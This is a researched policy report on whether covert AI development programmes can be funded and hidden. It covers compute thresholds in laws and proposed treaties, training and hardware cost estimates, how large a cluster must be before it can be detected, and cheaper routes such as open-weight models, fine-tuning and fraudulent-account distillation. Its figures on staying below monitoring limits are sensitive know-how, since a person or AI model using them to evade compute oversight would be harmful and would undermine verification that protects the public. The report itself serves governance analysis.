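# Money, computing power and secrecy as limits on covert AI programmes

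## What a covert AI programme is and the argument that it cannot be afforded

A covert AI programme is an effort to develop or run advanced artificial intelligence in which the people behind it hide its existence, owner or purpose from the authorities. Policy researchers worry about such programmes mainly because a law or treaty limiting AI does little to restrain a project that inspectors don't know about. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judged that states probably did not yet run large secret AI facilities, but warned that this might change.

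One reason to doubt that anyone could build such a thing in secret is the cost. A frontier model, meaning one close to the most capable at the time, takes thousands of expensive chips. A covert actor has to raise, move and spend the money for them without drawing attention.

The actor may hide the programme's existence, its owner or only its purpose. A government that builds an unlisted data centre (a building full of networked computers) hides the programme's existence. If a front company (a business that appears lawful and hides the real buyer or purpose) buys the equipment, the authorities may know all about the building but have the wrong name for its owner. As an example of a hidden purpose, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it could be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

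Ordinary commercial secrecy does not make an AI programme covert. AI companies routinely keep their methods and data from competitors, but tax offices, regulators and chip suppliers know who they are and what business they are in. A company that openly trains a model above a legal limit is not covert either, and the remedy is to enforce the limit. Scher (2026) similarly writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that governments can agree to inspect a known organisation, but that the main difficulty with an unknown one is detecting that its project exists.

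A covert programme does not necessarily break any AI law. Neither the European nor the Californian law discussed below forbids a training run because of its size. An actor may hide its programme because its money comes from crime, because export controls (government limits on selling listed goods abroad) bar it from buying the chips, or because of what it plans to do with the model.

Four kinds of actor could have such reasons. A small extremist group has committed members but little money and no business to use as cover. A criminal organisation may have a large income, but it has to disguise the source before spending it in lawful markets. A lawfully funded firm hiding one project already has money, staff and perhaps chips, and has to conceal only how it uses some of them. A state agency working through front companies has a public budget and some power over domestic inspectors, and hides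 mostly from other states. Scher's shorter list consists of covert state projects, established AI developers, and rogue academics with few resources, who he thinks would progress slowly if at all. It omits criminal organisations, although they have the greatest need to hide the money itself.

### What it takes to build and run a model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, used to calculate an output, such as an answer, from an input, such as a question. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous collection of text and other data. Developers then adapt the model to particular tasks through further training, called post-training. Running the finished model does not change its parameters. Producing one answer takes very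 little arithmetic compared with training, but a service with many users can use a great many chips.

All this requires specialised chips, electricity, data and skilled people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide are able to advance the frontier of AI. He writes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

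A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training runs are usually measured by the total number of FLOPs they use, and hardware by how many it can perform per second. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of one H100, which is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A hundred slower chips might add up to ten H100-equivalents.

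The two measures together give the length of a run. Scher and colleagues take 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and assume 8-bit numbers, at which the chips work twice as fast, and 50 percent utilisation. The doubling and the halving cancel, so each chip delivers about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The set then needs 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Extending their assumptions to larger sets gives these times:

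| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, and large clusters may well perform worse than they assume. The times also cover only a single successful training run and leave out the experiments that come before it.

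### Three yardsticks and a moving frontier

The three columns correspond to one proposed limit and two laws. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it above 10²² FLOP. The ban would start slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Other proposals use different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list outright bans starting at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

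Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps that threshold and allows the Commission to amend it as technology changes. The Commission had earlier said that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and put the cost of such a training run in the tens of millions.

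California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, this total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material changes, and the department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition. The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November 2026 that the main attempts over the past year had all been executive or agency actions, and that Congress had not passed a law overriding them.

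All three numbers measure work done by computers, and the same amount of work yields more ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in a little over four. Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier models is growing four to five times a year, according to 2024 work by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán that Scher and colleagues also cite.

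The threefold figure is a historical average, so a covert planner could not count on it. Progress can come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of savings by itself. Small projects may also get less than the average because, as Scher notes, the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the scale of training.

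Whether a covert actor can afford advanced AI therefore depends on whether it aims for the frontier, which takes more FLOP every year, or for a fixed capability, such as that of a named past model, which takes fewer each year. The second target also matters for safety. *California SB 53* (2025, archived by AGORA) states that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future.

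### The argument in six premises

Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could enforce their treaty because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. This is a short version of the argument that a covert programme is unaffordable. The full version, for an actor that has to pay in secret, is as follows.

1. Developing a frontier model costs a very large sum.
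2. No cheaper route gives the same capability.
3. A covert actor cannot raise that sum unnoticed.
4. Laundering, the disguising of illegal money as lawful income, loses or exposes much of it.
5. Nobody can turn the money into chips discreetly.
6. The site and the staff cannot stay hidden long enough.

If all six premises hold, no covert actor can develop a frontier model. Premises 1 and 2 determine how much the programme costs, and the other premises depend on that amount, because a small purchase would not concern a bank or a power company. Premises 3, 5 and 6 are separate obstacles, any one of which would stop an actor if it held for that actor without exception. Premise 4 is weaker, since losing much of the money stops only an actor that cannot raise more.

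Part of this fits in one line. Let *C* be the ordinary price of the hardware and *R* the money the actor raises. Let *u* be the usable share, the fraction left to spend after laundering fees and frozen funds, and *m* the illicit markup, the price through hidden channels divided by the ordinary price. Leaving other costs aside, the actor can pay only if

*u* × *R* ≥ *m* × *C*

If, for illustration, the usable share is one half and the markup is two, the actor must raise four times the ordinary price. That would stop a poor group but only inconvenience a rich one. Premises 4 and 5 therefore hold against a rich actor only if somebody notices the transfer or the shipment and acts on it.

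The argument is very weak without premise 1, because small sums and small sites attract little notice. The premise seems to hold for frontier models, as long as the best models continue to need the most hardware. It becomes weaker each year for any fixed level of capability, because better methods reduce the hardware needed.

Premise 2 fails when an actor can get a finished model instead of training one. Scher and colleagues accept this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They write that many models above their limit will already be public and that preventing people from using them is not feasible. The actor then avoids the cost of the original training and pays only to run the model and perhaps to adapt it. Premises 3 to 6 still apply, but to a much smaller budget. The actor gets roughly the capability of the model it copied, so it can reach the frontier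 this way only if somebody publishes a frontier model or fails to guard one.

Premise 3 does not apply to anyone with a lawful budget. A firm can charge a hidden project to its ordinary research spending, and a state agency can draw on secret appropriations. Neither starts with criminal proceeds, so premise 4 hardly applies to them, and the case against them depends on chips, site and staff. Premise 4 matters a great deal for a criminal organisation, which could spend nearly all its income if laundering were cheap and safe. An extremist group has little to launder, so it would gain almost nothing from cheap and safe laundering.

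If premise 5 fails, buyers can get chips at some markup, and the inequality above determines who can afford them. The best evidence for the premise is the narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. They conclude that authorities could track every new AI chip from the factory onwards. Their conclusion concerns what a treaty could achieve, and is weaker evidence of what sellers and customs officers catch now. It also doesn't address a firm that bought its chips lawfully and lies only about their use.

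Premise 6 depends on both the size of a site and how long it must stay hidden, because a larger site finishes sooner but is easier to detect. Scher and colleagues consider sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those below 100. Their treaty would accordingly allow no unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The premise is weaker at the lowest yardstick in the table above, 10²⁴ FLOP, because 100 H100-equivalents could reach it in about four months. It is far stronger at 10²⁶ FLOP, where a site of 1,000 would have to stay secret for three years and finishing in four months would take 10,000.

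The people involved are a separate risk, since any of them may talk. Scher puts whistleblowers first among his ways of finding covert projects. He also expects AI systems to take over much of the research within several years, which would leave fewer people who know about the programme. Discovery has to come before the run finishes. If it comes later, premise 6 fails, and closing the site does not recover the model, because its parameters are a file that anyone inside could have copied.

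## What it costs to build a frontier model

The first premise of the argument, which few people would dispute, is that a frontier model is very expensive. But published figures for a single model can differ by a factor of twenty because they count different things. The same training run costs very different amounts for a company that will use its chips for years, a customer that rents them for three months and a buyer that must pay for all of them upfront.

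### Three ways to cost a model

Much of the public evidence comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI chips, models and companies. They estimated the cost of models in three ways.

Their preferred measure is the amortised cost, which charges a training run only with the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus electricity. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. From the past rate of improvement, Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware keeps about 72 percent of its value after a year. For short runs, the hardware part of the cost is then roughly

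value of the hardware at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

A 90-day training run uses up about 8 percent of the hardware's value. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million, making them the most expensive publicly announced runs at the time.

The simpler rental method multiplies chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) by the price of renting that chip over the internet from a cloud company. Its estimates are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think this overstates what large developers pay, since most own their chips or have private rental deals.

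The full cost of developing a model also includes experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. It is much harder to estimate, and Cottier and colleagues did so for only four models. Staff pay made up 29 to 49 percent of the total with company shares included, and 19 to 33 percent without them. Electricity made up only a few percent. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the amortised hardware cost of the whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million.

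None of these figures is precise. Cottier and colleagues think their amortised costs for models trained on ordinary AI chips could be off by a factor of three or four. They could check their estimates against only two models whose developers had published both the computing and the cost. One was Meta's OPT-175B, whose training logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $700,000. All three methods leave out the cost of the building and of buying training data.

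The amortised cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues fitted this trend to 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. If the trend continues from GPT-4, a run will cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said in April 2024 that companies would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. This seems too high for OpenAI at least, because Epoch AI later estimated that all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 together cost about half that.

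Newer estimates mostly describe machines and companies instead of single models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, at $7 billion. It estimates that the hardware cost of the leading machine is growing by a factor of 1.9 each year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

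A good part of that money is spent on serving customers, which a covert programme would not have to do on nearly the same scale. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 expenses, which relies on press reports of the company's accounts, puts the total at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing for customers. The company totals are therefore a poor guide to the cost of one hidden model, though they give a fair idea of what frontier developers think they must spend to stay at the frontier.

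### Why a covert buyer pays the upfront cost

The upfront cost is the price of buying all the hardware before training starts. Cottier and colleagues estimate it at $800 million for GPT-4, twenty times the amortised figure. The hardware's owner did not lose that whole sum on GPT-4, because the machines could do other work afterwards, but somebody had to find the money or credit before training could begin.

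A lawful company has several ways to ease the upfront cost. It can borrow against the hardware, as SpaceX did when it secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. When the run is over, it can train another model, serve customers, rent out the spare capacity or sell the machines. A covert buyer can do only some of this. A lender will want to know what the loan is for, and selling several thousand secretly acquired chips creates a second set of records for investigators to find. The buyer can still train another model on the chips, so the money is not wasted, but the buyer needs all of it at the start.

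The resale value that a hidden owner gives up was unusually high in 2026. According to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported by Asianet Newsable, every type of chip the firm tracked rented for 9 to 143 percent more than it would have if its value had fallen evenly over six years. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent since January. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose about 28 percent of their value in a year, which was reasonable for the period they studied, but prices for used computing power rose in 2026.

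There are two important exceptions. A firm that hides a project inside a lawful business may already own the chips. It then gives up only the other work they could have done, so the amortised cost is about right. An actor that rents chips avoids the upfront cost, but the provider knows how many it uses and for how long.

### Renting or buying

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, would take about 6.9 million chip-hours on H100s if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its 16-bit maximum. Finishing in 90 days would require about 3,200 chips, or about 1,300 under Scher and colleagues' more optimistic assumptions.

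At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, 6.9 million chip-hours cost about $14 million.

Buying is more complicated, because a chip is useless without a server around it and a network between the servers. Cottier and colleagues compared the prices of complete Nvidia servers and the eight chips inside them across three generations of chip, and found that a server costs about 1.64 times as much as its chips. They also used an estimate that the network accounts for 19 percent of the cost of the whole cluster, which multiplies the price by a further 1.23. Together these factors double the price, so a chip that costs $25,000 on its own costs about $50,400 installed, and 3,200 of them cost about $162 million.

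The formula above gives an amortised cost of about $13 million for the same run. This is about a twelfth of the purchase price and very close to the rental cost, as expected in a competitive market.

Both assumed prices are somewhat out of date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of completed rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 and the median advertised price at $3.53. The evidence on purchase prices is weaker. Epoch AI uses $26,000 as the H100's price in 2025, down from $30,000 in 2023. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, but Spheron rents out computing power and has an interest in making purchase look expensive. The table uses both ends of Spheron's range. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times the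 Californian threshold and more representative of a frontier run.

| | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 6.9 million | 347 million |
| H100s needed for 90 days | 3,200 | 161,000 |
| Rent at $2.00 an hour | $14 million | $694 million |
| Rent at $2.74 an hour | $19 million | $951 million |
| Rent at $3.53 an hour | $25 million | $1.2 billion |
| Purchase at $25,000 a chip, installed | $162 million | $8.1 billion |
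| Purchase at $35,000 a chip, installed | $227 million | $11.3 billion |

These prices exclude any illicit markup, the building, the electricity and the staff. Cottier and colleagues think their purchase estimates are accurate to within a factor of two. The table's figures for the larger run may be too high, since a buyer of 161,000 chips should get a lower price per chip than a buyer of one. The totals are of the same order as the $7 billion for Colossus. The rent for the larger run is close to the $1 billion that the older cost trend gives for the start of 2027, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement could easily be chance.

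A frontier developer would no longer buy H100s. The chip came out in 2022, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears about four years after the chip does. According to Epoch AI's price data, Nvidia's newer GB300 has 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. If the server and the network still doubled the cost, the smaller run would need about $72 million of hardware and the larger one about $3.6 billion. These are probably best-case figures. They rely on the maximum speeds in the chips' specifications, which real training runs never reach, and on server factors that Cottier and colleagues worked out for much older machines.

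Renting the newest chips has also become expensive. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that an hour on Nvidia's B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 some days later, compared with $4.55 a year earlier. Customers cannot always get chips at the quoted price either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described rental capacity without a long contract as sold out for every type of chip in early 2026. A newcomer that wants 161,000 chips for three months would need capacity equal to almost a tenth of OpenAI's total, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

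The financial obstacle therefore depends greatly on how many chips a covert actor needs and whether it can rent them or must buy them. Renting 3,200 chips takes the price of a large house in an expensive city, or perhaps two, while buying 161,000 takes several billion dollars before any training begins.

### The experiments behind the final run

Each figure in the table covers one successful training run, but every developer also has to do a lot of unsuccessful or exploratory work to get there. Developers test ideas on small models, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tried to measure how much of the total cost comes from this other work.

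Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. To see whether this pattern was peculiar to OpenAI, Denain and Wu studied MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They took research computing costs from those disclosures and estimated the cost of the final runs separately, using the size of each published model, a plausible range of chip efficiency and a chip rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

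| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much lower total, 1.2 to 4 times the computing used in the final run, with a median of 2.2. All three companies are above that range. The two estimates measure slightly different things. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing one model, and reasoned from cases such as OPT-175B, whose developers said the total was roughly twice the largest run. Denain and Wu count everything a company's researchers did in a year, including basic research and unsuccessful projects. A covert programme with a single narrow aim would probably fall between the two, although it would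 also make mistakes that an experienced laboratory would not.

The extra work multiplies the bill for anyone who rents computing power. The bill for the $19 million run rises to $42 million with the multiplier of 2.2, $84 million with MiniMax's ratio and nearly $200 million with OpenAI's, which is about what buying would cost.

For a developer that owns its chips, the experiments mostly add time. The same 3,200 H100s that do the final run in 90 days can also do the experiments, but the whole programme then takes about 200 days with the multiplier of 2.2, 13 months with MiniMax's ratio and two and a half years with OpenAI's. This would only be a delay for a lawful company, but a hidden one has to keep the site secret for the whole period or buy more chips to shorten it.

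### Can a follower skip the experiments?

The usual reply is that a developer who comes second doesn't need to explore. Denain and Wu explain why this might be true. Ideas spread through publications and rumour, a competitor can train on a leading model's answers or work backwards from its behaviour, and knowing that something is possible saves a lot of wasted effort. If followers do skip much of the exploration, final training runs should take up a larger share of their computing than of OpenAI's.

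Unlike Z.ai, MiniMax fits this, but its figure is uncertain. About 40 percent of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12 percent, the same as Z.ai's. That 12 percent is a lower bound, because the total still includes the research behind the video models. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question, which seems right.

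Absolute spending is a better test than the share spent on final runs, because a follower could spend far less on everything and still have the same proportions as OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai spent 23 to 35 times less on research computing than OpenAI did, and they produced competitive models, though not the best ones. This suggests that following is much cheaper than leading, but not that it is cheap or that anyone has managed it by paying only for the final run.

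The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show what a company following the frontier pays. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $72 million on staff, according to Epoch AI. In the first nine months of that year, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff. Both companies worked and hired openly. They rented most or all of their chips from cloud companies, so neither paid the upfront cost of a large cluster. A covert programme to do the same work would have cost at least about $200 million a year.

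DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known evidence on the other side. In its December 2024 technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek said that training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many commentators took this as the price of building a model close to the frontier.

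The figure is believable as the rent for one final run. The model's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, spread over that many chip-hours, come to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, slightly less than the worked example assumes. DeepSeek stated openly that the figure excludes all its earlier research and its experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. If DeepSeek divided its computing between experiments and final runs in a similar proportion to the three companies above, its research computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

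The rental figure also excludes the price of buying the machines. DeepSeek reported using a cluster of 2,048 H800s for a run of just under two months. At the installed price of $50,400 used above for an H100, that cluster would have cost about $103 million, eighteen times the rental figure. A covert actor that cannot rent would therefore need something like $100 million in hardware to repeat DeepSeek-V3, rather than $6 million. It would also need a team as good as DeepSeek's, which may be harder to get than the hardware.

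A follower that starts from an open-weight model does avoid most of these costs.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

The costs given so far are for a stated number of operations. The cost of a fixed capability falls every year, because chips do more work per dollar and methods improve.

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance every year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. There was almost no gain until the middle of 2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures cover purchases, and rental prices have risen. According to SemiAnalysis, a one-year contract for an H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so an actor that waited those five months for cheaper computing would have paid almost 40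 percent more to rent the same chip.

Estimates of progress in methods range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. They differ mostly because they measure different things.

The low estimate, like the one Scher and colleagues use, is based on how well a model predicts text. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed to reach a given accuracy of prediction halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their 95 percent interval was five to fourteen months. Learning to predict text uses most of the computing in training, and researchers have long measured it in the same way. The measure leaves out gains from post-training, which gives current models much of their skill at coding and mathematics.

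Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. He is well placed to know, but he published no data to support the guess, and he made it in an essay arguing for export controls.

Scher gave the high estimate at the end of 2025, suggesting that what he called catch-up progress might be as fast as sixtyfold a year. He measured how quickly the training compute needed to match a given score on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) fell once some model had reached it. This is closer to what a covert follower would care about, because it counts every kind of improvement, including better data, post-training and learning from the answers of stronger models. But it also depends on whichever released model reached the score with the least training compute, and a small model tuned for the tests can match a large one's score without matching its general ability. Scher presented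 it as a quick analysis that might contain serious mistakes.

The choice of rate matters enormously. This table starts from the worked example, 3,200 H100s running for 90 days, and shows how many of the same chips the same ability would need later:

| | Threefold a year | Fourfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1,070 | 800 | 54 |
| After two years | 360 | 200 | 1 |
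| After three years | 120 | 50 | less than 1 |

The last column is hard to believe as a forecast, because it implies that an ability that needs a $162 million cluster today will need only a single chip in two years. The sixtyfold rate may well describe how fast the cheapest imitators caught up on some tests over a particular period, but it is much less likely to hold year after year for the same ability. An imitator that learns from a stronger model's answers also needs access to that model, which the model's owner can cut off.

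Even at the slow rate, with methods improving threefold a year and hardware by 49 percent, the cost of the cluster falls from $162 million to about $8 million in two years. That makes the price of equipment a much weaker obstacle, but an actor would still have to pay for experiments and staff and learn the better methods, some of which companies keep to themselves.

At the frontier, the hardware bill rises instead, because training compute grows four to five times a year. Even if each operation gets cheaper by the same 49 percent, the bill would still roughly triple each year, taking the $8.1 billion in the first table to more than $70 billion in two years. This projection is crude, but the leading companies do seem to be planning on this scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes infrastructure plans costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly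 more than the companies can raise alone. If the industry's most successful fundraisers may struggle to finance frontier models openly, an actor that must do so secretly has very little chance unless it is a large state.

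## Cheaper routes: open, copied and stolen models

An actor that trains its own model from scratch bears all of these costs, but it may not have to train one. It could download a published model, train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, or steal the better one. The argument's second premise, that no cheaper route gives the same capability, holds only if all three routes fail.

### Downloading a published model

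An open-weight model is free to download. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek published in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is almost as much as the 10²⁵ FLOP run costed above, so anyone who downloads the model saves about $19 million in rent or $162 million in hardware, plus the cost of the experiments.

The drawback is that the best models are closed, meaning their owners keep the weights (parameters) on their own servers. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models, whose weights are published, lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. An earlier Epoch AI study, which ran to October 2025, found a lag of three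 months.

This test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in as few as 5 percent of statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch AI also warns that its figure may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public and private tests and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. Newer results on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source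 AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that one open-weight model matched a closed one from only 3.4 months earlier, but on a public index. For practical work, six to eight months is probably a better estimate than four.

The lag hardly matters for many purposes. A criminal, for example, needs only a model that is good enough for the job. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models so profitable.

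### What it costs to run and adapt one

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them, which in practice means two servers of eight. Those 16 chips cost about $800,000 at the installed price used above, or $44 an hour to rent at $2.74 each. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

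Storing each parameter in half a byte would fit the same model on one server, with some loss of quality. Smaller models need much less memory. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the performance of models small enough for consumer graphics cards lagged that of frontier models by a year or less.

Heavy use takes more chips. NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where the operator can see the customer, and that running a model locally makes misuse harder to monitor. A small group using one copy can therefore avoid detection much more easily than a fraud operation that needs thousands of copies at once.

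Further training can be very cheap. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token (a word or part of one) for each parameter in use. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for any one token, so training it further on a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 running at the speed assumed above would take about 92 hours and cost $250 to rent. Training on a trillion tokens would cost $250,000.

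These are best-case figures. Training needs several times as much memory as running a model, unless the actor adjusts only a small part of it. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its score, takes more computing power because the model has to generate every attempt. The actor must also find suitable data and people who know how to use it. Even so, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues think small teams or even individuals could use such methods to make published models considerably more capable (*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND).

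An actor that relies on downloaded models depends on developers choosing to publish them. Alibaba, one of the main publishers of open-weight models, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own servers. If other companies do the same with their best models, open-weight models will fall further behind closed ones, although nobody can recall the models already published.

### Training on a better model's answers

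Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work or write practice tasks for it. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It is controversial when a developer does it with a competitor's model without permission.

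Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Press coverage of its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave much larger figures. Those for Alibaba are in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), those for Moonshot in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, and those for DeepSeek in 24tv.ua's Russian-language *Афера десятилетия*.

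| Company | When | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | announced February 2026 | over 150,000 | part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | announced February 2026 | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| MiniMax | announced February 2026 | over 13 million | part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 |
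| DeepSeek | two weeks in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | not given |

According to Anthropic, in some of the later exchanges Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' questions to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers, and then used those answers as training data.

The American security agencies made a broader accusation on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and named OpenAI's GPT models as targets of five of them. It called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the technique made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

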